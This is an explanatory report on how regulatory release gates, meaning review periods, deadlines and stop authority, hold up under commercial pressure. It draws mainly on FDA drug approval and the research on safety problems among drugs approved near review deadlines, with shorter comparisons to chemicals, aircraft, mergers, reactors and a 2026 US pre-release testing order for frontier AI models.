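# Review Periods and the Power to Stop a Release: How Safety Gates Hold Under Commercial Pressure in Drugs, Aircraft, Other Industries and Frontier AI

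## What is a release gate?

A company in the United States that wants to try a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company can start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which keeps the trial from starting. The FDA may also let the trial begin sooner.

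A release gate is a point at which a product may not go further until someone with authority agrees or a set time has passed. Governments run such gates for medicines, aircraft, chemicals, nuclear reactors and large mergers, and since 2026 the US government has run a loose version of one for the most capable AI models. People disagree about whether these gates still work when every week of delay costs a company money.

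The 30 days are a *review interval*, the time reserved for examining a product before release. The *default on expiry* is what happens if the interval ends without a decision. For a drug trial, the default is to go ahead. A drug has to pass further gates before it reaches a pharmacy, and each requires more evidence than the last. Gates in such a series are *checkpoints*. *Stop authority* is the power to refuse a release, suspend it, or halt a product already in use. The clinical hold is a broad form of stop authority. The FDA can impose one before a trial begins or while it is under way, as the agency explains in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

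The review interval is only part of the time that a gate adds to a release. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a pilot programme to get drugs into human trials faster. The agency hopes to shorten a period that begins with the preparatory studies, well before it receives an application.

### Who has to wait, and who has to decide

The phrase "mandatory review period" covers two different rules. A *minimum wait* protects time for examination by barring the company from proceeding until a set period has passed, however sure it is of its product. A *review deadline* limits that time by setting a date by which the regulator is supposed to decide.

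Many review periods are deadlines for the reviewer, though they sound like guaranteed pauses for safety. The best known are the FDA's deadlines for deciding whether to approve a drug for sale. The agency has six months for "priority" drugs, which offer something existing treatments do not, and ten months for most others. It does not have to use the full ten months. The deadlines exist because patients and drug companies complained that reviews took too long.

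A date in a statute is not always a real deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time together with a penalty for missing it. US law gave the FDA 180 days to rule on a new drug as early as 1962, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models the way aircraft are licensed. Yet Carpenter and colleagues treat drug reviews as having had no time constraint in the two decades before 1992. That changed in 1992, when Congress tied money to review times.

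Some gates have both kinds of rule. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand, and the agency must reach one of five findings about the risk within the review period, according to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substance Control Act* (2024). Even if the decision is late, the statute, which OMB.report reproduces, allows manufacture only after the agency has made its finding. The EPA refunds the fee in full for a late decision, unless the company caused the delay.

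The distinction blurs when a company may go ahead unless the regulator acts. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), companies planning a large merger must wait 30 days, and may then close the deal unless the government has asked for more information or obtained a court order. This minimum wait also puts pressure on the agency, because officials who have not acted by day 30 lose their easiest chance to stop the merger. The drug-trial rule has the same effect, and the FDA has acknowledged that it leaves reviewers little time. The length of an interval therefore means little unless one also knows whom it binds and what happens when it ends.

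Three terms are specific to AI release gates. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A *pre-release evaluation* is a set of tests of a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards that the developer or an outsider runs before users get access. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published rules for which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and when it will not release a model.

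The table lists seven US gates. An aircraft type certificate is the government's approval of a design rather than of an individual plane. The reactor figure comes from a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set itself fixed deadlines. The AI entry comes from a June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

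| Gate | Length | Whom it binds | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug trial | 30 days | Company | Trial may begin |
| Drug approval | 6 months (priority) or 10 months (standard) | Regulator | Drug stays blocked |
| New chemical | 90 days | Both | Chemical stays blocked; EPA refunds the fee |
| Aircraft type | No fixed length | No clock for either side | Design stays blocked |
| Reactor licence | 18 months at most, under the 2025 order | Regulator | Reactor stays blocked |
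| Large merger | 30 days, longer if the agency asks for more information | Company | Merger may close |
| Frontier AI model | Up to 30 days of government access before release to selected partners | No one; the scheme is voluntary | Release may go ahead |

The last row describes the order as written, but not everyone agrees that it works that way in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that AI companies can no longer safely decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, and the public lost access to them.

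### Refusing a new product and halting an old one

Stop authority covers two powers that differ in who bears the burden of proof. When a regulator decides on a new product, the company usually bears it. *Certified Safe* calls this approval regulation, in which a firm cannot legally sell a product until the regulator has explicitly approved it based on tests that demonstrate its safety. If the tests are poor, the regulator can decline to approve the product without showing that it is dangerous.

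A product already in use is lawful and earns money, and people may depend on it. To stop it, the regulator generally has to act first and find evidence that something is wrong. This can be much harder than stopping a product before release, as a case from 1937 shows. US law did not yet require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles, and more than 100 people died. The legal ground for seizing the drug was a technicality, that the label called it an elixir, which should contain alcohol, and it had none.

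The 1938 law that followed required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This moved the burden of proof to them only partly, since the FDA had just 60 days to reject an application.

In merger review, by contrast, the government bears the burden from the start. The companies have to file papers and wait, but the agency has to go to court to block the deal outright.

### How commercial pressure reaches a gate

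Commercial pressure means any push towards release that comes from lost revenue, rivals, investors, or politicians acting for these interests. A patient group that wants a medicine sooner may also push for release, sometimes alongside the manufacturer, but for a different and often good reason.

Much of the pressure comes from the schedule. An examiner with a fixed deadline has less time for each application as more come in. The FTC once complained, in an announcement quoted by the law firm Freshfields, that a "tidal wave of merger filings" was straining its ability to investigate before the statutory deadlines. How much a wait matters also depends on the industry. Ninety days is a small part of the years it takes to develop a drug, but *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the June order, points out that it is longer than an entire product cycle for an AI company.

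Fees can also give a regulator its own reason to finish on time. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA user fees that help fund its reviewers, and in return the agency has had to meet its review deadlines for nine drugs in ten. Carpenter and colleagues note that missing this target put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk. But the fees also paid for more reviewers, so they may have made some reviews better as well as faster.

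In some industries, safety findings are made by a *delegated examiner*, an employee of the manufacturer who acts on the regulator's behalf. US aircraft certification relies heavily on this arrangement. The argument for delegation is that the company knows its own design better than any government office could, but the company also sets the examiner's salary and controls the examiner's career.

Companies can also appeal to political leaders above the regulator. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the AI order on May 21, 2026, but postponed it. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and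 the signed order sets 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from the lobbying firm BGR. This doesn't prove that the calls caused the cut. The cut was not necessarily bad, either, since the commentary that complained about product cycles thought 30 days was probably the better choice for a voluntary scheme.

A company that waits may also lose customers to a rival that does not. *Certified Safe* lists skimping on safety because of intense competition among the main reasons to regulate AI. A minimum wait that applies to every competitor removes some of this pressure, since nobody gains by skipping it. A voluntary wait does not reduce the pressure, and neither does a national rule if the rival is abroad.

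### Four tests of whether a gate holds

A gate holds if the examiners base their decisions on the evidence about the product and not on the cost of delay. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what they would have decided with no money at stake, so one has to look for signs. A gate that holds can still do harm by keeping a useful medicine from people who need it, and none of the four tests below would detect that.

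The people in charge of a release gate should sometimes refuse or delay a product. If they have approved everything for years, the review may be a formality, or it may be so credible that companies don't submit their weak cases. The FTC observes that merging companies sometimes abandon a deal once they learn that the agency is likely to challenge it, so the deal is never formally refused. Counting refusals can also overstate how strict a review is, since some may happen because of the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues remark that rejecting a drug just before the deadline often only returns the work to the company, at little risk to the FDA's reputation.

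If examiners decide when they have seen enough evidence, their approvals should be spread over the review period. A spike in the final weeks suggests that the deadline determined when they decided. Carpenter and colleagues found such spikes in drug approvals after 1992. A spike is evidence about the timing of decisions, but not about their quality. They compare the deadline to a dean's rule that professors spend no more than 30 minutes reading each term paper. The rule changes nothing for a professor who used to spend 15 minutes. One who used to spend an hour will read faster, but won't necessarily grade worse. Checking for a spike also requires a deadline and a record of decision dates. Reviews of aircraft types have no deadline, and for AI models the record is missing. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026, but in October Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open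 Questions* that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The third test is that products released under high pressure should not fail more often than the rest. For drugs, the usual measure is the *post-market safety event*: a withdrawal, serious warning or safety alert after approval. Of the four tests, this one is closest to what the public cares about and the hardest to interpret. Drugs that reviewers approve just before a deadline may have been difficult cases from the beginning. Carpenter and colleagues adjust for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but still attach the usual caveats to causal claims. Safety events are also recorded only when somebody notices a problem, so a drug with few warnings may be safe or may just have had little scrutiny. Refused products have no comparable record, because nobody used them.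 A somewhat higher failure rate could also be worth accepting if many patients got an effective treatment earlier, a possibility that Carpenter and colleagues leave open.

Finally, regulators should use their power to halt even when doing so is expensive. Stopping a product that brings in billions is harder than withdrawing one that hardly anyone buys, and it shows that the authority exists and that someone is willing to use it. It does not show that the decision was right or that safety was the reason. The export controls on Anthropic's models were clearly costly. The Center for American Progress grants that they may have been legitimate, but gives the administration little benefit of the doubt because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. The absence of halts is just as ambiguous, since a regulator whose earlier checks worked well would have few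 dangerous products to withdraw.

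## How does a drug get approved, and where can it be stopped?

The FDA can stop a drug before the first human trial, during the trials, when the company applies for approval, and at the final decision. A stop is often temporary, because the company can answer the FDA's objections and try again.

| Checkpoint | Evidence needed | Who can stop the drug | What the company can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
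| First human trial | Laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing details, a trial plan | FDA | Answer the objections and ask the FDA to lift the hold |
| Trials in progress | Results so far, above all on safety | FDA, the ethics boards at trial sites, or the company | Redesign the trial, wait, or give up |
| Filing check | A complete application | FDA | Supply what is missing and apply again |
| Final decision | Proof that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | FDA | Resubmit, appeal or withdraw |

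### Before and during the trials

During the 30-day wait before a first trial, FDA reviewers can impose a clinical hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the doctors running the trial are not qualified, or if the company has sent too little information to judge the risk. In later trials, they can also impose one if the design clearly cannot answer the question the trial is meant to address. A hold may cover all of a drug's trials or only some, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (IND stands for investigational new drug).

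To get a hold lifted, the company has to respond to every problem on the FDA's list. The agency aims to reply within 30 days, and did so for 263 of 288 responses in the fiscal year ending September 2024, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. If it misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold until the agency lifts it, unlike at the start, when a trial can go ahead if the review period expires without a hold.

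The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 clinical holds in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 234 in 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. These totals do not show how often the centre refuses new trials, because it can also put a trial on hold after it has started. The centre receives about 1,500 applications for first trials a year, and in fiscal year 2013 it put about 9% of them on hold.

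Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and is mainly meant to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients and normally supplies the main evidence for approval.

No formal FDA gate separates these phases. Once the first application is in effect, the company can send the agency a plan for the next trial and begin when an ethics board agrees. The company also meets with the FDA, most importantly at the end of phase 2, when the agency tells it what a phase 3 trial would have to show. The company may ignore this advice, but it then risks paying for a large trial that the FDA later finds inadequate. It can also ask the FDA to agree in writing to a trial's design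 in advance. The FDA handled 107 such requests in fiscal year 2024.

Most large phase 3 trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. In a typical trial, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is getting the drug, but the committee can see the results for each group while the trial is still running. It may recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people, is unlikely to show a benefit, or works so well that nobody should stay on the placebo. The trial plan normally sets the statistical thresholds for stopping in advance, because checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real effect.

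The committee only advises the company, which makes the final decision. US rules do not require a committee for most trials. Still, its advice is hard to ignore. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer cholesterol drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, out of about 15,000 patients in total. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on the drug, but it ended the whole programme within days. If it had continued, it would have had to defend that choice to the FDA and the ethics boards, and probably in court.

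Such stops are a small share of the total. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* sorted 28,561 stopped trials by the reason given in a public register. About 3.4% stopped over safety and 7.6% because of negative results, such as signs that the drug would not work. The most common reason, at 37%, was that too few patients enrolled. The people who ran the trials reported these reasons and may prefer to give harmless ones.

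### The application and the decision

When a company thinks it has enough evidence, it applies for approval. The FDA spends the first 60 days checking whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it, and the company has to fix the gaps and apply again.

For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the review deadline runs from the end of those 60 days, so the six-month and ten-month goals fall eight and twelve months after submission. If the company submits major new material during the review, the agency can extend the deadline by three months. The FDA reports a median time to approval of 8.0 months for priority drugs in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, so the typical priority approval comes at the deadline. Researchers have studied whether this timing lets more unsafe drugs through.

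The FDA can call an advisory committee of outside experts for difficult cases. The experts question the company and the agency's own reviewers in public and then usually vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

The FDA ends its review by approving the drug or sending a *complete response letter*, which refuses approval and lists the problems. A company that resubmits can expect an answer in two months if the changes are small and in six if they are large. Companies can also appeal to more senior officials, though few do. The FDA issued 16 responses to major disputes of all kinds in fiscal year 2024.

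The FDA approved 76% of the priority applications filed that year and 68% of the standard ones at first review, according to the summary of its report to Congress, which would mean that about a quarter to a third failed the first time. But the body of the report describes the 76% as a share of *approved* applications. If so, it leaves out drugs that never won approval, and the real failure rate is higher. The share also varies a lot from year to year. For standard applications from fiscal year 2020, it was only 50%.

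About half of the drugs refused at first are later approved, at least in older data. FDA scientists followed 302 new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half at first review and 71 of the other 151 later.

Until recently, the public often didn't know when the FDA had refused an application. A company that had kept its application secret could receive a refusal letter, fix the problems and resubmit without the public ever hearing of it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, but all were for products it had later approved, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The bigger change came that September, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. Wicks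 and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, note that the public had never had access to such letters before.

The FDA paused publication of complete response letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then posted 14 more in July (Fierce Biotech, 2026). By November it appeared to have paused again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Without the letters, outsiders cannot check what the FDA objected to or whether the company fixed it, which makes it harder to judge whether the gate holds.

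### One drug from refusal to approval

Elamipretide, made by Stealth BioTherapeutics, treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles. Only about 150 people in the United States are known to have it, too few for a normal phase 3 trial. Stealth's main trial had 12 patients. In the placebo-controlled part, they did not walk significantly further on the drug than on placebo. Those who stayed on the drug afterwards did get stronger, but by then they and the researchers knew they were taking it.

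Stealth applied for approval in August 2021, and in October the FDA refused to file the application. The company applied again in January 2024, and the agency accepted the application for review. On October 10, 2024, an advisory committee voted 10 to 6 that the drug was effective. The FDA moved its decision date from January 29 to April 29, 2025, then missed the new date. In late May it refused to approve the drug.

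When the FDA refused the drug, it offered to consider the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as grounds for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it gathers more. Stealth's chief executive, Reenie McCarthy, said that announcing this in a refusal letter was confusing and inefficient, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*. Stealth resubmitted in August, and the FDA approved the drug on September 19, 2025.

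The company had no new trial between May and September, but the FDA had changed the measure on which it was willing to base an approval. Patients had no other treatment, and their families had campaigned hard for the drug. Whether the agency was sensibly flexible about a very rare disease or gave way to pressure is a matter of judgement.

### Who pays for the review, and who sets its pace

A company applying with clinical data paid the FDA about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. Every five years, Congress has to renew the law that authorizes these fees. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over what the money will pay for and how fast reviews should be. It also consults patients, doctors and consumer groups. The resulting review goals go to Congress in a "commitment letter."

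The current Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) expires on September 30, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose money it needs to pay reviewers. This gives the agency a strong reason to reach a deal with the companies it regulates, although Congress can still change the terms.

The FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032, published in August 2026, leaves the goals for reviewing new drugs unchanged, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026). Companies that run an early trial in the United States would pay half the usual application fee. An outside assessor would study how to reduce first-round refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. The two main industry groups support the deal, and one praised it for "reducing unnecessary review delays". Fewer refusals would be welcome if they came from better applications, but not if reviewers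 simply became more reluctant to refuse.

Part of the fee money would be reserved for rebuilding the review staff. The FDA lost many people to layoffs and early retirement in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). It has also had no permanent commissioner since May. The White House withdrew its nominee in November, though analysts cited in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) said the withdrawal shouldn't disrupt the agency.

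Official figures do not yet show a sharp drop in on-time decisions. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had decided 22 of that year's applications for drugs with new ingredients and biological products, all of them on time. But another 47 were still pending, so it is too early to judge the full effect of the staff losses. Even before the layoffs, in fiscal year 2024, the agency scheduled 79% of its most urgent meetings with companies on time, against a goal of 90%.

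### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025, while the agency was short of staff, its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, announced a "national priority voucher" scheme, under which a company could expect a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, including a lower price and manufacturing in the United States.

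*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. Several reached patients at least eight months sooner, including the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss. Officially, the standard of evidence stayed the same. The review team made its own recommendation, a council discussed it with senior officials, and the usual FDA centre made the final decision.

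Critics doubted that the scheme worked this way in practice. They complained that the selection was opaque and that the scheme had no basis in statute, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). Some also suspected that companies got vouchers in return for price cuts or investments that the administration wanted. If so, a company could get a faster review for reasons unrelated to the evidence on its drug. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, but at least four decisions missed their targets by weeks or more.

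Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the scheme. The health department says the scheme is still running, but McGovern notes that the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and that career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still enrolled.

### Europe stops the clock

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses most new drugs for the European Union, has 210 days for a standard review, counting only the days when its assessors are working. Around day 120, they send the company a list of questions, and the clock stops until the answers arrive, normally within three months. It often stops again around day 180, usually for about a month. The EMA's committee then gives an opinion, and the European Commission has 67 days to make the legal decision. With the pauses and the Commission's decision included, the process can easily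 take more than a year.

The pause matters most when an application has a problem that the company could fix. In the United States, the deadline stays the same while the company works on its answers, unless it is extended by three months. Reviewers who are still unsatisfied by then have to refuse the drug, miss the deadline, or approve the drug despite their doubts. European assessors can wait for the answers without exceeding their time limit, so they have one less reason to approve a drug too early. But patients also have to wait, and the pauses don't count against the European agency's record.

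## Do review deadlines let more unsafe drugs through?

The FDA approves many drugs shortly before a review deadline. If reviewers sometimes approve drugs because time is running out, those drugs should have more safety problems later than other drugs. Most studies that checked found that they do, but the first published figures were too high, and the FDA's own researchers found no link.

### The first study and its correction

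In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

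The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, their odds of withdrawal would be 2 to 98, or about 0.02. An odds ratio of 5.5 would raise the odds for near-deadline drugs to about 0.11, which means that about 10% of them would be withdrawn. They would be about five times as likely to be withdrawn, close to the odds ratio, because withdrawal is rare in this example. If 30% of other drugs were withdrawn, the same odds ratio would mean that about 70% of near-deadline drugs were, making them only a little over twice as likely to be withdrawn.

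FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that July. Carpenter admitted the study had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems in the corrected data, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

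The correction weakened the result but did not eliminate it, lowering the implied odds ratio for the two problems combined from about 5.3 to about 3.4. The published figures of 5.5 and 4.4 came from the uncorrected data and are best not used. The percentages also represent very few drugs, about 13 near a deadline and 11 at other times, so a few missing warnings could change the result a lot.

### Approvals move with the deadline

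The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is much harder to dispute. In a 2012 study of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting in each month of review. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, then became nearly twelve times less likely by month eight. Before 1992, when the FDA faced no penalty for being late, relatively few approvals came in month six.

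The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The peak in approvals moved with it, from month 12 to month 10, so the peak probably doesn't only reflect how long drugs naturally take to review. There are also smaller peaks in month 9 for priority drugs and month 13 for standard ones, which match the deadlines after a three-month extension by the FDA.

The safety part of the 2012 study covers 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals were so rare that the second estimate is very imprecise, and anything from about 1.5 to 30 would fit the data. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to have a dosage form taken off the market, but that difference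 could easily be chance.

Carpenter and colleagues then repeated the analysis, matching near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. The results varied with the method, but no version showed near-deadline drugs to be significantly safer. This still doesn't independently confirm the 2008 study, because the two analyses must share most of their drugs.

A deadline could do harm by rushing the label, which the FDA usually settles at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to review and debate applications. The inspectors were concerned about a "rush to finalize drug labels". Deadlines may also reduce outside advice. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among drugs with deadlines,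 those approved just before the deadline seemed less likely to get a committee meeting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The study did not test whether skipped meetings or hurried labels led to the later safety problems.

If review deadlines mainly lead to inadequate labels, the FDA was often right to approve the drug but wrong about the warning. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a company can keep selling a drug with a boxed warning, while a withdrawal means that nobody can manage the risk well enough for the approved use. Most of the events in these studies are warnings, so "unsafe drugs" is too strong a term for much of what they count. Patients who took a drug before the warning appeared may still have been hurt.

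### Two studies that disagree

In 2017, two teams tested the link again on partly overlapping sets of drugs and came to different answers.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of them had at least one post-market safety event over a median of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. According to the BMJ, the FDA had approved 52 of the drugs within 60 days of their deadline. Those drugs had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

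Downing's team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as drugs with longer reviews. If speed alone made reviews worse, those drugs should have had more events. A priority drug approved at its six-month deadline was both reviewed in under 200 days and approved close to its deadline, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that short reviews are dangerous in general. It does suggest a problem with approvals made close to a deadline, though Fricker notes that the researchers called for more research on both speed and deadlines.

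The other study came from inside the FDA. Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal database of 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of them had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The time between a drug's approval and its review deadline did not predict either outcome.

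One reason for caution about this answer is that the study had only 11 withdrawals and 30 warnings. With so few events, it could easily miss an effect as large as the one Downing's team found. Schick and colleagues also left out biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, and did not count safety communications, which made up nearly half of Downing's events. A weaker reason for caution is that the FDA has an obvious interest in this answer, and one of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli, had written to the journal in 2008 to dispute Carpenter's data. Carpenter also had a position to defend by then.

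Priority status did predict safety problems in the FDA study, where drugs with a priority review were 3.5 times as likely to get a later boxed warning. This doesn't necessarily mean that six months is too short, because priority drugs are for more serious conditions, where "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable", according to a line from the study quoted in Mezher (2017), *FDA Officials*. The result also doesn't hold in every study. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, found more serious safety events among priority drugs in a simple comparison, but did not find priority to be an independent predictor after accounting for other features of the drugs. Carpenter and colleagues found no significant effect of priority status on any of their measures.

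### Surges without a deadline

Regulators also approve more drugs at certain times that no review deadline explains. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 drugs approved in the United States and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% abroad, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia.

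The three economists think drug approvals surge in December because officials are finishing pending work before the year ends. As far as they could tell, no agency had a yearly quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Formal review deadlines differ from country to country, so they are unlikely to explain a December surge everywhere.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The excess per drug was larger in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, as one would expect if workload mattered. In the US data alone, the main result is only borderline significant, though it becomes clearer after adjusting for how often doctors prescribed each drug.

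One of the study's own checks is a reason to be wary of the holiday results. US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year should look normal, because American officials have no reason to hurry then. Side-effect reports as a whole are normal for these drugs, but an appendix table shows roughly two-thirds more reported deaths, a statistically significant difference that desk-clearing can't explain. One bad drug could have a large effect on this result, because few drugs are approved in any single week and the analysis counts a drug several times if it treats several diseases. The December figures deserve more trust because they are based on many more drugs.

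Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the EU. The lower figure comes from a short calculation:

- US and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December.
- A drug approved in another month collects about 1,200 side-effect reports on average.
- An extra 20% for each December drug makes about 18,500 more reports.
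- About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths.

The higher figure depends on less conservative assumptions. Both figures rest on the assumptions that rushing caused the entire December gap and that the drug caused every reported death. A report only means that somebody suspected the drug. Many side effects also go unreported, which would push the true number up. The estimate suggests that a 20% difference could matter a great deal, but it is not a count of people known to have died. It also leaves out any benefit to patients from getting the drugs.

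If desk-clearing is the problem, a longer review period would not fix it. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs an agency can approve in one month, or giving December approvals a second look in January before the drugs go on sale.

### Hard cases and close watching

Drugs approved near the deadline may be the difficult ones, which would have caused more safety problems however long the FDA had spent on them. The low rate of safety events after short reviews fits this explanation well, since the FDA may have approved the easy drugs first.

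There are several reasons to doubt that drug difficulty fully explains these results. The most difficult drugs often miss the deadline, and Carpenter's studies put those drugs in the comparison group, which should make the near-deadline drugs look better. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA approved at a similar point in the review before 1992. If a long review were only a sign of a difficult drug, the two groups should have had similar problems, but Carpenter and colleagues report that the near-deadline drugs did worse. The December results also count against this explanation, because drugs do not become harder to assess at the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel, either in their chemistry or in how they act on the body.

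Still, reviewers know things about a drug that never enter a researcher's dataset. A reviewer with a vague worry about the liver data may hold the application until the last week, and the worry may turn out to be justified. Statistical controls can't fully exclude the possibility that drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier to begin with.

Closer monitoring could also produce more warnings even if the drugs were no different. In Canada, reports of side effects rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only about doubled, according to *How safe are new drugs*. Yet the share of drugs eventually withdrawn stayed about the same for drugs approved throughout 1990 to 2009.

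Such changes mostly distort comparisons between one period and another. Carpenter and colleagues adjust for the year of application, so closer monitoring would affect their results mainly if drugs approved near the deadline were monitored more closely than other drugs of the same age. This could happen if, for example, reviewers with doubts asked the company for follow-up studies, which then found a problem. In that case, the later warning would be a sign that the system was working.

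Counting only withdrawals would avoid some of this, since a regulator is unlikely to withdraw a drug just because it is getting attention. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* notes that withdrawals are rare and may depend on more than safety. Broader measures can include many minor actions. In January 2026, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reported that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence had a later safety action, but only six got a new boxed warning and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Most of the rest had ordinary additions to the label. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the faster route made these drugs riskier.

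### What deadlines reveal about company pressure

The studies show that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs. Approvals just before a deadline probably lead to more safety warnings later, but the studies have not proved it. The estimates run from no detectable difference in the FDA's study to roughly a threefold increase in Carpenter's. Even in the corrected 2008 data, 85% of the near-deadline drugs had neither a withdrawal nor a new black-box warning.

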